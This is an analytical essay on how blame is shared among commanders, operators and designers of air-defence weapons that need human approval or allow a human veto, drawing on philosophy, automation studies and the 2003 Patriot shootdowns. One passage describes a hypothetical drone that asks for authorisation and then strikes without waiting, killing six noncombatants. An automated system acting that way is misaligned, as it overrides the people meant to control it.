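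McMahan's test depends partly on whether the protection was already working and could continue by itself. A required approval meets both conditions, since it blocks every launch even if the whole crew is asleep. On this test, a commander who drops the requirement does harm. A veto protects an aircraft only if the operator acts each time, so an operator who fails to abort leaves the protection unfinished and merely allows the harm. If doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it, the commander has more to justify than the operator, even though both contributed to the same strike.

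The timing complicates this, because the firefighter moved the net before it had caught anyone. Similarly, when a commander changes the mode at the start of a shift, the approval step has not yet blocked a launch at the airliner, which may still be on the runway. A commander who had introduced the approval step could argue that it was their own protection and not yet in use, so they were as free to withdraw it as the firefighter was to move the net.

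But the firefighter did not light the fire, whereas the commander is responsible for both the missile and the safeguard against it. The commander is more like the owner of a fierce dog who stops chaining it up, and nobody would say that the owner had merely withdrawn help from the neighbours. The comparison with the doctor fails for the same reason, because an illness kills the patient, while the commander's own battery kills the passengers.

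Some weapons have no approval step to remove. A commander who switches one on starts a dangerous sequence in Foot's sense, and Gaeta would say the commander performs the attack. It would be odd if the commander's responsibility depended on whether the battery had been off or in a consent-based mode an hour earlier.

Even so, a commander who does harm may be justified, for example in protecting a ship's crew from a missile attack. McMahan also doubts how much the distinction between doing and allowing harm can matter. Suppose someone must either kill one person to save two or let the two die. McMahan finds it hard to believe that how a person acts on a single occasion could matter more than the whole of the extra life lost. That doubt weakens an operator's plea that they only allowed a strike. It also means that a commander's choice of mode should depend largely on how many missed threats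 and wrongful strikes each mode is expected to produce.

### Deciding in advance not to reconsider

In *Fire and Forget* (2021), the philosopher Duncan MacIntosh offers commanders a defence by arguing that it can be right to activate a weapon and then refuse to reconsider. He assumes the commander is well informed, has decent aims, and chooses the action with the best expected moral result.

Such a commander may have several reasons not to reconsider. People often think more clearly before a battle than during it, and a plan can protect them from later confusion or temptation. A threat may deter an enemy only if the enemy expects the commander to carry it out. Some weapons, such as bullets, cannot be recalled once fired, and adding a radio link to make a weapon recallable might let an enemy take control of it. In some cases, MacIntosh would omit both human approval of each strike and a pause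 for a human veto, because either would slow the weapon down and lead to worse results.

New facts are an exception. If far more people are about to die than the commander predicted, the commander has a reason to reconsider. Pity is not a reason to call off the attack if the commander knew beforehand that it would tempt them to do so, because the plan already took it into account. The mere possibility of a mistake is not a reason either, since anyone who stopped for that would never act.

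Suppose a commander chooses the exception-based mode and tells the operators to leave the abort key alone. The commander knew that some tracks would be ambiguous and decided that the weapon should fire at them anyway, so that decision probably already covered C's uncertainty. If the decision was reckless, the commander should answer for it. But B knows that the target is an airliner, and a plan for shooting down attackers gives B no reason to let the launch continue, despite the order.

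An operator may also receive less conclusive evidence. Suppose that 15 of the 20 false alerts come with a civilian transponder signal, and that 5 of the 980 real threats send one too, as a disguise. Before any alerts appear, the commander can expect 98% of them to be real. Once an operator sees the signal, the chance that the alert is real falls to 5 in 20, or 25%. Even if the commander was right to choose the mode, the operator should then abort unless a missed threat is more than three times as bad as a wrongful strike.

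An order never to intervene therefore goes further than MacIntosh's argument. The exception for new facts is useless unless someone or something is looking for them. MacIntosh would let a machine do this, provided it decided correctly. In one of MacIntosh's own examples, a weapon on an aircraft carrier shoots at whatever appears on its radar, giving priority to large, fast, close objects that don't answer a civilian challenge. MacIntosh reasons that anything above a carrier is an enemy, but a stray airliner with a broken transponder could meet the same criteria, and the weapon would wrongly shoot at it.

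### Command, cooperation and extended will

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that nobody could fairly take the blame if an autonomous weapon killed unjustly. Schieman replies in *The Soldier's Share* that commanders already answer for killing they do not carry out themselves, and that they have a duty to make sure whoever or whatever kills under their command can do so within the rules of war.

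Schieman's main example is a human soldier. Steven Green, an American serving in Iraq, took part in the rape and murder of a fourteen-year-old girl and killed her parents and sister. The army had waived his criminal record to let him enlist. He had told a psychiatrist, a chaplain and the battalion commander that he wanted to kill Iraqis, yet the unit kept him on duty. Schieman thinks Green's leaders would have been negligent even if he had killed nobody, but their negligence does not reduce his guilt.

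Schieman applies the same idea to Captor, a US Navy mine that released a torpedo when it detected what seemed to be an enemy submarine. The mine could recognise a sound but not judge whether an attack was justified, so commanders had to choose a time and place where its mistakes were unlikely to kill civilians. By that standard, a commander has a lot to explain if they run a battery in its exception-based mode beside a busy air route, put B at the console after B has threatened to shoot down an airliner, or make D work for twenty hours without sleep.

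As a legal argument, this would face Spadaro's objection that a weapon cannot be a subordinate. But Schieman treats the weapon as a tool, and the moral claim requires only that someone has the authority to decide how others use it. The claim holds commanders to a stricter standard than the law often does, because they may deserve blame for incompetence as well as for bad intentions.

*Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)* (Miller, 2025) puts more emphasis on cooperation. Roughly, people act jointly if each intentionally does a part towards a shared end, believing that together they will achieve it. Each person is responsible for their own part and, jointly with the others, for the result. Commanders who deploy an exception-based weapon are jointly responsible for that decision. The operator's responsibility depends on how much the veto lets them do.

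| Situation | What the operator can do | Responsibility on Miller's account |
|---|---|---|
| There is time and information to judge each target | Override any strike for good reasons | The operator shares responsibility with the commanders |
| A mass attack has too many targets to judge singly | Stop the whole automatic process before or during the attack | The operator answers for failing to stop the process when required, but need not judge each target |
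| A single attacker comes too fast for an informed judgement, with civilians nearby | Press the override, but only as a guess | The commanders who chose to deploy the weapon answer for the result |

The last row describes a veto that exists physically but is of little practical use. Miller thinks deploying such a weapon might still be justified if the attacker would otherwise cause massive harm to civilians.

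The definition of joint action has awkward results for B and D. B wants to destroy an airliner and the commander wants to defend against attackers, so they don't share an end. D never intended to leave the key alone. Both can still be responsible for failing to do their jobs, but neither clearly acted jointly with the commander in destroying the airliner.

In *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, Nathan Wood (2026) gives the people who deploy a weapon an even larger role. The paper is about weapons that no one can stop after launch, but its argument also applies to a weapon whose operator stays silent. Wood borrows a distinction between the "policy loop", in which people set the rules that a weapon follows, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out. For Wood, meaningful control depends on the policy loop.

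A weapon extends its user's will if the user understands it and limits it well enough to foresee what it will do. Suppose an anti-tank weapon cannot tell a tank from a bulldozer. A careful commander keeps it away from building sites, or uses it at night when the bulldozers are parked. If it hits a bulldozer anyway, the commander took a known risk, like a soldier who throws a grenade into a building from which the enemy is shooting. Wood calls the users "authors of all outcomes".

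Other systems have the opposite effect and lead people to hand their judgement over to a machine. Wood's example is software that recommends targets. People who simply defer to it have no meaningful control, even if they approve every strike. A consent-based operator who accepts whatever the software suggests may therefore have less real control than a commander who has carefully set up an exception-based weapon. That is a good objection to judging control by whether somebody pressed a key, although the approval step still guards against lapses.

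Treating every outcome as the commander's own act seems too strong in B's case. The commander wanted the battery to destroy attackers, and shooting down an airliner defeats that purpose. It is B's will that the weapon carries out. *The Start Button Problem* (Calderonio, 2025) raises a similar doubt about machines that behave unexpectedly. In an imaginary car factory, a worker presses the start button, and the robots change the car's design because a part is missing. The machines are not morally responsible, but it may be too much to hold the worker fully responsible for a result that nobody at the button could have foreseen or controlled. A commander who knows that a battery sometimes mislabels airliners can't use that excuse.

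### What designers decide

Designers do not choose when an engagement takes place, but they influence every one by deciding how soon the notice appears, what it shows and what happens if nobody responds.

The time C has to decide can depend on them as much as on physics. Suppose an engagement leaves twelve seconds for a decision and a competent check takes ten. If the software processes the track for eight seconds before notifying anyone, C has only four. The commander cannot recover those eight seconds, but can refuse to use the exception-based mode where C would need them.

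The designer's wording of the display may also decide whether an operator aborts. Lena Trabucco, a specialist in AI and international law, discusses this in an essay for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point. An operator may respond differently to a screen that reports a 95% chance that a target is hostile than to one that stresses the 5% chance that it isn't, although the information is the same.

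Michael Santoro, a professor of management also writing for the Modern War Institute, argues that people have the most control at the design stage. Any system has to balance missed threats against wrongful strikes. Santoro wants institutions to set that balance beforehand, because a stressed operator with seconds to decide and no better information than the computer will not set it well. Operators would instead watch for signs that the whole system was going wrong.

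This is persuasive when the operator has no better information. An operator who can telephone civilian air traffic control has better information, given time to use it. The right balance also depends on the surroundings, because the exception-based mode becomes harder to defend as the share of false alerts rises. Designers can't know whether a commander will use the battery in open water or near an airport, but they can provide a consent-based mode, test how often the system mislabels civilian aircraft and tell commanders what they found. If they do this and a commander ignores the warnings, most of the blame belongs to the commander. The commander may have a good excuse if the designers hide the error rate.

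Santoro would judge designers by the standards that armed forces already use to separate honest mistakes from negligence and deliberate wrongdoing. An engineer who followed sound procedures in good faith is less to blame than one who ignored a known fault. Likewise, how much the official who bought the system is to blame depends on how carefully that official examined it.

### A drone that did not wait for an answer

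Trabucco imagines a Reaper drone that detects what it identifies as enemy forces in a vehicle in a remote area and predicts that they will reach a residential area in fifteen seconds. It requests authorisation from its operators to strike. The operator is still deliberating with three seconds left. The drone fires with one second left, having received neither an approval nor a rejection, and six noncombatants die. A campaign planner had earlier authorised the drone to strike in remote areas. Trabucco thinks it is a mistake to ask only whether the operator had meaningful control, because designers and planners had earlier chances to exercise it.

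The scenario leaves out whether the operator knew what would happen if they did not respond. A request for authorisation suggests a consent-based weapon, but the drone behaved like an exception-based one.

If the operator believed the drone would wait, they may have deliberately stayed silent to prevent the strike while they thought. It would be perverse to blame them for failing to abort. The designers should answer for the misleading request, and so should the planner if they knew about the default and failed to explain it. MacIntosh's argument would not help the planner much, because the request suggests that somebody meant a human to decide at the last moment. If the planner also expected the drone to wait, the drone was not extending the planner's will in Wood's sense. The planner's fault would then be using a weapon they did not understand, which Schieman would count as a failure of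 command.

If the operator did know that the drone would strike unless they aborted, they were in C's position, with about fourteen seconds to decide. By McMahan's test, the planner did harm by setting the drone to strike without approval, and the operator allowed that harm. MacIntosh would permit the operator not to abort unless they had learned something the planner had not accounted for, such as that children were in the vehicle. On this view, needing more time to think would not oblige the operator to abort.

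Schieman would ask whether the planner had good reason to trust the drone in that area. Restricting it to remote places is a sensible precaution, but a place fifteen seconds' drive from homes is barely remote. For Miller, the operator shares responsibility if fourteen seconds were enough for an informed judgement. If they weren't, the commanders are responsible for the deaths, and they can't justify the strike as necessary to prevent massive harm. Wood would call the planner the author of the deaths, as long as the planner understood the drone and it followed the planner's rules.

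The drone's default is hard to defend because holding fire loses its operators a convenient moment to strike, whereas a ship's gun that holds fire may let a missile kill the crew. Suppose letting a real target go leads to one death on average and a mistaken strike leads to six. The exception-based mode would then do less harm only if fewer than one in seven of the drone's alerts were false. The planner would need good evidence of that before treating an operator's silence as permission.

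### Whether the blame adds up to a fixed total

The commander could have prevented all 4 wrongful strikes in the earlier example by requiring approval, and the operator could have prevented them by rejecting the targets in time. If we measured responsibility by what each person could have prevented, both would be fully responsible. Holding the commander responsible would not then reduce the operator's responsibility, although saying that responsibility "moves" suggests that it would. Similarly, the failures of Green's leaders do not make him any less guilty.

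Compensation works like a fixed sum. If a court awards the victims' families ten million euros, whatever the state pays reduces what the operator has to pay. People may wrongly assume that blame works the same way.

Sometimes the same fact increases the commander's blame and reduces the operator's. A commander who knowingly gives C four seconds for a ten-second check has acted badly, and C has an excuse. But C's excuse is that C could not identify the aircraft in time, and that excuse would be just as good if a storm had shortened the window and nobody were to blame. B had plenty of time, so B would be no less guilty even if the commander had been reckless.

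Another worry is that if enough people share responsibility, nobody will really answer for the deaths. The designer can blame the commander, who can blame the operator, who can blame the designer. MacIntosh defends spreading responsibility on purpose in some cases. Several drone operators might attack one target together, like a firing squad, so that none of them knows who killed it. If they could watch and recall their drones, each might withdraw on learning that theirs was likely to be the fatal one, and the target would survive. Not knowing spares the operators' consciences, but if the wrong person died, an investigator would have the same trouble finding out whose drone was responsible.

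A firing squad has an officer who gave the order, and armed forces can likewise record who chose the mode, for what area and on what evidence. Miller would also assign joint duties to particular posts beforehand, and would consider making a unit criminally liable when its members are jointly to blame for a terrible result. Commanders would normally face heavier punishment than their subordinates. These measures would make it harder for everyone to blame somebody else. Sometimes no one would be guilty still, because even a justified choice of mode will probably lead to some wrongful strikes. After such a strike, the commander owes the victims' families an explanation and the state may owe them compensation, but no one deserves punishment.

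### A veto that mainly protects other people

In practice the blame may go to the wrong person. The researcher Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame when an automated system they had little control over fails. The name comes from the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. The operator absorbs blame that might otherwise reach the people who designed the system or decided how to use it.

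A nominal veto can easily put an operator in that position. Suppose C's battery shoots down the airliner after a four-second window. An investigator can see from the log in a minute that the abort control was working and that C did not press it. Finding out why the window was so short, how often the computer mislabelled airliners and who approved the mode might take months, and would involve people with more power than C. The commander can truthfully say that a human was supervising the weapon, so the veto shields the commander from blame quite well even though it gave the airliner almost no protection.

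To guard against this, an investigator could give the same alert to other trained operators, with the same display, workload and time limit. If hardly any of them stop the launch, C's failure is weak evidence against C and much stronger evidence against the people who designed the window or relied on it. If nearly all of them stop it in time, C needs a better excuse than the working conditions. The investigator would have to hide the outcome from the operators, since those who know they are about to see a mislabelled airliner will look for one.

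Consent-based operators can end up as moral crumple zones too. Someone who has four seconds to approve each target, and no way to check the computer's label, can do little except withhold fire. If they approve a strike on an airliner, the log will contain an approval in their name, which looks even worse than C's silence.

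## Does the mode change what operators do?

If operators approve nearly everything the computer proposes, approving a strike takes no more judgement than letting the veto window close. Even then, an operator who approves seems to have looked at the target and reached a decision, while one who doesn't veto may not have thought about it at all. That impression makes approval look like the more serious act and suggests that consent-based weapons will catch more of the computer's mistakes.

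The 1,000-alert example assumed that an operator judges equally well in both modes. Researchers tested parts of that assumption in the 2000s and early 2010s, mostly with pilots. Two Patriot shootdowns in 2003 show what air-defence crews did when they believed missiles were incoming.

### Pilots who had to approve the computer's proposals

Flight computers on airliners can also either propose an action and wait for the pilot's consent, or act unless the pilot steps in. In a survey of 206 airline pilots, most often citing control as their reason, pilots strongly preferred the computer to wait. They were more willing to let it act by itself when time was short, they were busy or the task was less critical. More than three quarters said automation had surprised them at some point.

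Pilots may want control without using it well. In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) had 30 Boeing 757 pilots fly eight descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control. The automation needed the pilots' consent, and each descent contained a different conflict. In some, the instruction contained incompatible goals; in others, the flight computer carried it out incorrectly.

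The pilots often missed these conflicts, especially under time pressure, and so let the computer go ahead. They did worst when the fault lay in how the computer carried out the instruction, especially when it did more than they expected. Olson and Sarter attribute this to poor feedback from the automation and the pilots' difficulty predicting what it would do next.

*Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001), a review for the US Air Force, explains why unexpected actions by automation are easy to miss. Pilots of highly automated aircraft now check the instruments they expect to change instead of scanning them all. In some aircraft, for example, choosing a different landing runway makes the flight computer delete all the altitude limits for the approach, and pilots who don't expect the deletion often don't look for it. An air-defence operator who expects missiles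 could make a similar mistake by checking that a track is fast and getting closer without considering whether a friendly aircraft might look the same.

Requiring approval therefore doesn't guarantee that anyone checks the proposal properly. But all the pilots in the experiment worked by consent, so we can't tell from the results whether they would have caught more or fewer conflicts if they had worked by exception. Olson also found that as automation took over the flying, pilots made fewer wrong control inputs but more often failed to step in when they should have. This doesn't settle the question either, because it compares flying by hand with supervising a computer, and an operator who approves a computer's targets is also supervising it.

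In *Effect of Pilot and Air Traffic Control Experiences and Automation Management Strategies* (Liu, Reynolds and colleagues, 2013), pilots, air traffic controllers and people with neither background operated a simulated drone, either by consent or by exception. Performance, workload and situational awareness did not differ significantly between the two modes or among the three groups. *The Effect of Pilot and Air Traffic Control Experiences & Automation Management* (Reynolds, 2009), a master's thesis that appears to describe the same experiment, measured how accurately and quickly participants processed images.

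This result is evidence against a very large difference between the modes, at least for that task, but the experiment could easily have missed a smaller one. Suppose operators fail to catch 10% of bad targets in one mode and 20% in the other. If 20 people work in each mode and each sees one bad target, we would expect about two failures in the better mode and four in the worse. Chance could easily produce a gap that small, but doubling the number of mistaken strikes would matter a great deal to the people in the aircraft.

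### Measuring an operator's share of the outcome

Douer and Meyer (2018) take a more mathematical approach in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, measuring an operator's causal responsibility by how far the outcomes differ from what one would expect from the computer's labels alone. The operator has no causal responsibility if the weapon always fires at what the computer labels hostile and never at anything else, and full causal responsibility if the labels don't help predict what the weapon will do.

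Let Y be the computer's label for a track, hostile or harmless, and let Z be the outcome, meaning that the weapon either engages the track or doesn't. The operator's responsibility is

Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. For an outcome that happens with probability p,

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0. H(Z | Y) is the average uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the label is known. The ratio lies between 0 and 1.

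Suppose the computer labels 500 tracks hostile and 500 harmless. The weapon engages 450 of the tracks labelled hostile and none of the others, so it engages 45% of all tracks, and H(Z) is 0.993 bits. It engages 90% of the tracks labelled hostile, which gives an entropy of 0.469 bits, and none of those labelled harmless, which gives an entropy of 0. Each label applies to half the tracks, so H(Z | Y) is the average of these two entropies, or about 0.234 bits. The operator's responsibility is 0.234 / 0.993, or 0.24.

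In a consent-based mode, this operator approved 450 engagements and withheld approval from 50. In an exception-based mode, the operator let 450 proceed and aborted 50. The weapon engaged the same tracks in both modes, so the calculation uses the same numbers and gives 0.24 each time. Douer and Meyer likewise describe the difference between the modes as whether the operator must act to put a choice into effect.

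This measure gives an operator who accepts every label a contribution score of 0, whether they approved 500 engagements or let 500 proceed without aborting any.

The two modes lead to different numbers of engagements when the operator sometimes runs out of time. If the operator runs out of time on 100 of the 500 tracks labelled hostile and accepts 90% of the other 400, the consent-based weapon engages 360 tracks. The exception-based weapon engages 460, because it also engages the 100 tracks on which the operator made no decision.

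| Operator | Responsibility, consent-based mode | Responsibility, exception-based mode |
|---|---|---|
| Decides every case in time and rejects a tenth of the tracks labelled hostile | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Lapses on a fifth of the tracks labelled hostile and rejects a tenth of the rest | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| Goes along with every label | 0 | 0 |

When operators run out of time, their score almost doubles in the consent-based mode, because the weapon departs from the labels more often. Their score falls in the exception-based mode, because the weapon follows the label whenever time runs out. Neither change has much to do with blame, since the formula treats an operator who falls asleep the same as one who refuses after careful thought, if both keep the weapon from firing.

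Douer and Meyer's model does not include lapses of this kind. It assumes a rational operator who knows how reliable the computer is, and it leaves out time. The two modes score equally partly because the model assumes the operator would make the same choices in both. The experiments with pilots and drones were meant to test that assumption.

The measure also averages over many engagements, so it can't be used to determine who was responsible for shooting down a particular airliner. For single events, Douer and Meyer describe an older formula, 1/(N + 1), in which N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the person's choice made a difference to the outcome. A could have saved the airliner by not approving the strike, and B could have saved it by aborting, without anything else changing, so N is 0 and the score is 1 for both.

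A and B score differently once each has a colleague. If a second officer had also approved the strike and one approval was enough, A would score ½, because A's refusal would have saved the airliner only if the colleague had refused too. If a second officer could also have aborted the strike but didn't, B would still score 1, because B could have saved the airliner alone. By this formula, an operator's responsibility for failing to abort doesn't shrink when others could have aborted too.

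Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested whether people feel responsible in the way these formulas suggest. In two laboratory experiments, participants sorted items into two categories with help from systems of varying quality. The model's predictions correlated strongly with how much participants contributed and with how much they thought they had contributed. The exception was participants who were bad at the task and had a very good system. They relied on it less than they should have, and so took on more responsibility than the model recommends.

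People in calm laboratory conditions seem to notice when they are contributing little. This is some reason to believe an operator who says that approving targets felt like a formality, but it doesn't excuse an operator who could have done more.

### An approval in about a minute

On the night of 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. A US Patriot battery was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. As the Tornado began to descend, the battery's computer labelled it an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, the symbol on the screen showed a missile coming straight at the crew. They sent an electronic challenge to identify it, received no reply, and fired. Their missile killed the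 Tornado's pilot and navigator.

Several faults had combined. The British inquiry concluded that the Tornado's transponder wasn't working, probably because of a power failure that the cockpit instruments didn't show. The battery could have used a simpler identification signal common to all coalition aircraft, but nobody had loaded the codes for it. The computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered many types from around the world, not just the ones Iraq was known to have, and were so broad that a descending jet could meet them.

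The battery seems to have been in a consent-based mode. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, writes that it needed human approval for each engagement, and that the operator accepted the computer's label and approved this one. The British summary also describes the crew as launching the missile. It does say that the battery was operating "autonomously", but this means that the crew had no direct link to their battalion headquarters and had to relay messages through a neighbouring battery.

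Other sources describe Patriot as more automatic than Scharre does. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, called Patriot's operating protocol in Iraq "largely automatic". Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, traces both shootdowns to the Army's habit of relying on automatic mode. Both describe how the Army used Patriot in general, so they don't contradict Scharre's account of the Tornado shootdown.

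The crew had only about a minute to decide, but that is much longer than the few seconds in which an approval can only be a reflex. The British inquiry thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have changed its label for the Tornado as the aircraft's flight path changed. Hesitating would therefore have saved the aircraft in a consent-based mode, but perhaps not in an exception-based one.

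But this crew did not hesitate, so the mode may have made little difference. The Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. This crew believed that a missile was coming at them, and they would presumably have let an exception-based weapon fire too. Bode and Watts's point that an approval can in effect become a veto therefore applies even when operators have a minute to decide, if their training discourages doubt.

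### An order that launched a missile by accident

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. Hawley writes that crews kept the batteries in automatic mode, in which Patriot fires unless an operator stops it, but put their launchers on standby. The computer could still track targets but could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to "ready".

On 2 April, radar interference produced a false track, which a battery reported as an incoming ballistic missile. The tactical director, who supervised the batteries from battalion headquarters, ordered them to bring their launchers to ready. In Hawley's account, the director only wanted to prepare for an engagement, and either didn't know or didn't remember that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired by itself. When the interceptor turned on its own seeker to look for the ballistic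 missile, it found a US Navy F/A-18 instead and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

Pilots call this kind of mistake a mode error, in which the same input has different effects depending on the mode. Olson gives the example of an Airbus A320 that crashed near Strasbourg in 1992. The crew tried to set the angle of their descent, but the autopilot's mode made the number they entered a command to descend at 3,300 feet a minute.

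The tactical director differs somewhat from all four imaginary operators. The director gave an order and a launch followed, as when A approved the strike on the airliner. By Bennett's test, the director made the launch happen, because almost nothing else the director could have done would have caused it. But the director had not decided to fire at anything, and knew no more than D did about the aircraft the missile would hit.

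US Central Command, which ran the war, published a different account. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), its summary said that two batteries had each mistaken the F/A-18 itself for a missile. Their reports seemed to confirm each other, which made everyone more confident, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. Hawley calls the order to make the launchers ready "tantamount to an order to engage", so the summary may be describing that same order as a launch order. The two accounts of what the radar detected are harder to reconcile.

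The difference matters for blame because, on Central Command's version, people at the command centre decided to fire, whereas on Hawley's nobody did. Central Command's version has them firing because they were sure a false label was correct, much like the crew that shot down the Tornado. Hawley's version has the advantage of explaining how the automatic mode and the standby order worked together, and Hawley led the Army's study of how crews' performance had contributed to the shootdowns. Scharre gives the same explanation but relies partly on correspondence with Hawley, so it is not independent confirmation.

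| | Tornado, 22 March | F/A-18, 2 April |
|---|---|---|
| Mode | Consent-based, according to Scharre | Automatic, with launchers on standby, according to Hawley |
| Time to decide | About a minute | Hawley and Scharre give no figure |
| What people did | The crew accepted the label and launched | The tactical director ordered launchers to ready, and one fired by itself |
| Result if nobody had responded before launch | No launch | No launch, because the launchers would have stayed on standby |

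The last row is surprising because in both shootdowns doing nothing would have kept the missile on the ground, so neither is a clear case of an operator letting a veto window close before launch. The standby order had turned an exception-based weapon into something close to a consent-based one. But the step that released the missile looked like a preparation, so someone could take it without meaning to approve a strike.

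Hawley notes that a Patriot operator can abort a missile in flight, and this is possible in either mode. When a launch requires approval, doing nothing is dangerous only after the missile has been fired. From then on, the operator who approved the launch is in the same position as one who merely allowed it, because the missile will continue unless somebody stops it.

### Whom the investigations blamed

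Central Command cleared the crew that shot down the Tornado. Its investigators found that the crew had followed the rules and had not been negligent, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Nobody faced charges or discipline. The British inquiry agreed that the crew had complied with the rules of engagement, but listed those rules among the contributing factors, along with the computer's criteria, the crew's training and lack of communications, the faulty transponder, the route set for returning aircraft and misleading instructions to aircrew. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame.

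The F/A-18 investigation was less clear about the people involved. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reported a finding that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, but Central Command's summary gave no details. Central Command nevertheless decided no disciplinary action was warranted. The pilot's father, who had flown in combat in Vietnam, told The Washington Post that he did not hold the soldiers responsible.

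Hawley, however, reports that an Army board recommended a formal reprimand for the tactical director for not terminating the engagement despite what it considered enough evidence after launch to do so. Hawley thought the reprimand unwarranted and called the board's reasoning an obvious case of hindsight bias, the tendency to think an outcome was easier to foresee than it was. Hawley believed the crews in both shootdowns had done what the Army trained them to do.

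The crew that approved a launch went unpunished, while the one person an Army board wanted to reprimand had failed to abort. If approving were always worse than failing to abort, we might expect the opposite. But the cases differ in other ways. The crew that fired on the Tornado had followed the rules against what looked like an attack on themselves, whereas the board believed that the director had seen evidence of a mistake. The Army clearly doesn't treat an omission as an excuse, but it would be unwise to conclude from these cases that it regards omissions as worse.

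The Defense Science Board found that Patriot's software, displays and procedures suited heavy missile attacks but were a poor match for a war in which coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties and Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles. It also found that the electronic identification system had performed very badly, as it had in many exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army had spent twelve years teaching the officers who controlled Patriot engagements to concentrate on ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had faded.

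Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, traces the problem further back, to designers who automated one function after another without working out what was left for the operators or whether people could do it. Tests had shown that the computer sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the Army neither fully fixed this nor warned crews about it in training. It then put inexperienced people in key positions. The Army's own board concluded that crews with such limited training should not be operating a system this lethal. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, also traces causes of the Patriot shootdowns to design decisions made long before the battle.

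These findings support the view that commanders and designers bear much of the responsibility. They also count somewhat against the prediction that operators will become moral crumple zones, who take the blame for everyone else, since the official inquiries mostly spared the crews. But sparing the crews didn't mean that anyone else was punished, and a list of eight contributory factors can make it hard to say who should have done what.

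US Patriot batteries carried out eleven engagements during the invasion, and two of them hit friendly aircraft. If those engagements were typical of the alerts crews would face, a commander could have estimated that 2 in 11 alerts were false. By the earlier formula, an exception-based mode would do less harm only if a wrongful strike were less than 4.5 times as bad as a missed missile. The true limit may well have been lower, because the count leaves out false alerts at which crews held their fire. But the coalition feared that Iraqi missiles might carry chemical weapons, which would have made a missed missile much worse.

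### What pressing the key is worth as evidence

An investigator could look at what an operator had refused to find out whether a logged approval reflected any judgement. Someone who approved all of the last 500 proposals may have checked each one carefully, or may have stopped checking after the tenth. If the Army had slipped 20 false targets into 500 proposals during an exercise and the operator had rejected 15 of them, the other approvals would be stronger evidence of judgement. Aborts would be equally informative in an exception-based mode, where an operator who stopped 15 of the 20 launches at false targets and let the other 485 launches continue would have shown the same judgement.

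This makes it hard to blame an honest operator more just for having approved. A second crew with the Tornado crew's training, screen and beliefs, but with an exception-based weapon, would see the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, accept it within a few seconds and wait for the launch. They would have thought about the target as much as the crew that pressed a key. Someone who agrees with Foot can still say that the crew with the key needed stronger evidence before firing. That is a reason to train crews to demand more evidence before approving, but a weak reason to condemn people whose commanders had taught them to do the reverse.

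B cannot use the research as a defence, because Olson and Sarter's pilots and the Tornado's crew missed things they would have wanted to catch, while B had already recognised the airliner.

Even when operators approve too readily, human control can limit the damage after a mistake. Scharre argues that if Patriot had been fully autonomous, with nobody able to halt it, the conditions that led to the Tornado shootdown could have recurred and the batteries might have shot down many more friendly aircraft. That seems plausible, because a day later another Patriot battery locked its radar onto an American F-16, whose pilot fired on the battery and destroyed the radar. But this protection depends on operators being able to stop the whole system, which they can also do in an exception-based mode.

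After the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, unless its own controllers specifically approved. Hawley points out that this was often too slow against ballistic missiles and in effect took Patriot out of the fight. Against aircraft, it had an advantage over requiring approval from a second person at the same console, because a controller with a wider view of the airspace might know that a Tornado was on its way home, while a colleague beside the operator would have been looking at the same mistaken symbol.

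## Do people blame a missed abort less than an approval?

An Army board wanted to reprimand Patriot's tactical director for a missed abort. In experiments, people tend to judge harmful acts more harshly than failures to prevent the same harm, though many see no difference. Jurors with this tendency might blame A, who approved the strike on the airliner, more than B, who for the same reason let an exception-based weapon carry it out.

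### The tennis player who kept quiet

Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991), in *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, tested the tendency with stories much like Rachels's paired cases. In one, John, an amateur, is about to play the tennis star Ivan Lendl in a club final. John knows that Lendl is allergic to cayenne pepper and that the club's salad dressing contains it. In one ending, John recommends the dressing. In another, Lendl orders it unprompted and John says nothing. In both endings, Lendl gets a stomach ache and John wins.

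Of 57 students at the University of Pennsylvania, 37 (65%) rated John's silence as less bad than his recommendation, and only one thought the reverse. In a second story, a witness lets the police fine the wrong driver, either by lying or by staying silent, and 68% judged silence less harshly. The students who saw a difference put it at an average of 28 points on a 100-point scale. Psychologists call this tendency omission bias, a term that implies it is a mistake.

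In a follow-up closer to the case of A and B, John is about to recommend the dressing when Lendl orders it anyway, so John would clearly have acted if necessary. Of 36 participants, 33 agreed that John's intention was the same in both endings, and only 10 of those 33 still thought that recommending the dressing was worse. The new wording may not explain the whole drop from 65% to 30%, because Spranca and colleagues also changed the question and left out the result of the match. But the drop suggests that most people would blame A and B equally if they knew that B had been ready to press an approval key.

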